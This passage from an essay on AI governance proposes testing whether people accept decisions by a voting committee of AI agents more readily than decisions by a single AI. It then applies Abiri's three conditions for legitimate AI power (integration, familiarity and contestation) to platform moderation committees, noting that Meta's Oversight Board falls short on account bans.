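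None of these experiments compared one AI decision-maker with several that voted. A researcher could test this by adding "one AI decides" and "five of seven AIs agree" to the options in Wang and colleagues' design. If people accepted the committee's decisions more readily than the single AI's, even when both had the same error rate, the vote would make decisions look more legitimate without making them more accurate.

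### Abiri's three conditions

Abiri proposes that law should help make AI power acceptable to the public through three principles:

- Integration: institutions that people already recognise as having authority, such as legislatures or regulators, should adopt and revise the rules.
- Familiarity: people should be able to find the rules, understand the reasons for them and predict how the system will treat them.
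- Contestation: people should be able to get an impartial review by a published deadline, with reasons and an effective remedy.

For a platform's committee, integration could mean that a regulator approves which accounts the agents may suspend and how many votes a suspension requires. Familiarity could mean that the platform publishes a short rulebook and a record of every change to it. The platform would have to keep some detection methods secret, but it could publish the possible responses, how long they last and how to appeal.

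Abiri reserves the strongest form of public rule-making for systems that significantly affect speech, opportunities or legal outcomes, and thinks lighter rules may be enough for other systems. A committee that can only isolate its owner's servers would probably fall under the lighter rules, while one that freezes benefits would not.

Because Abiri defines legitimacy as public recognition, a committee could meet his conditions and win acceptance but still lack the right to decide. He recognises that organisations can use rulebooks and review boards for show, and he sets practical tests for contestation. The provider should not choose which cases reviewers may hear, reviewers must have guaranteed access to the record, and appeals should visibly lead to remedies and changes in policy. Meta's Oversight Board currently fails the first test on account bans, because banned users cannot bring their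 cases to it.
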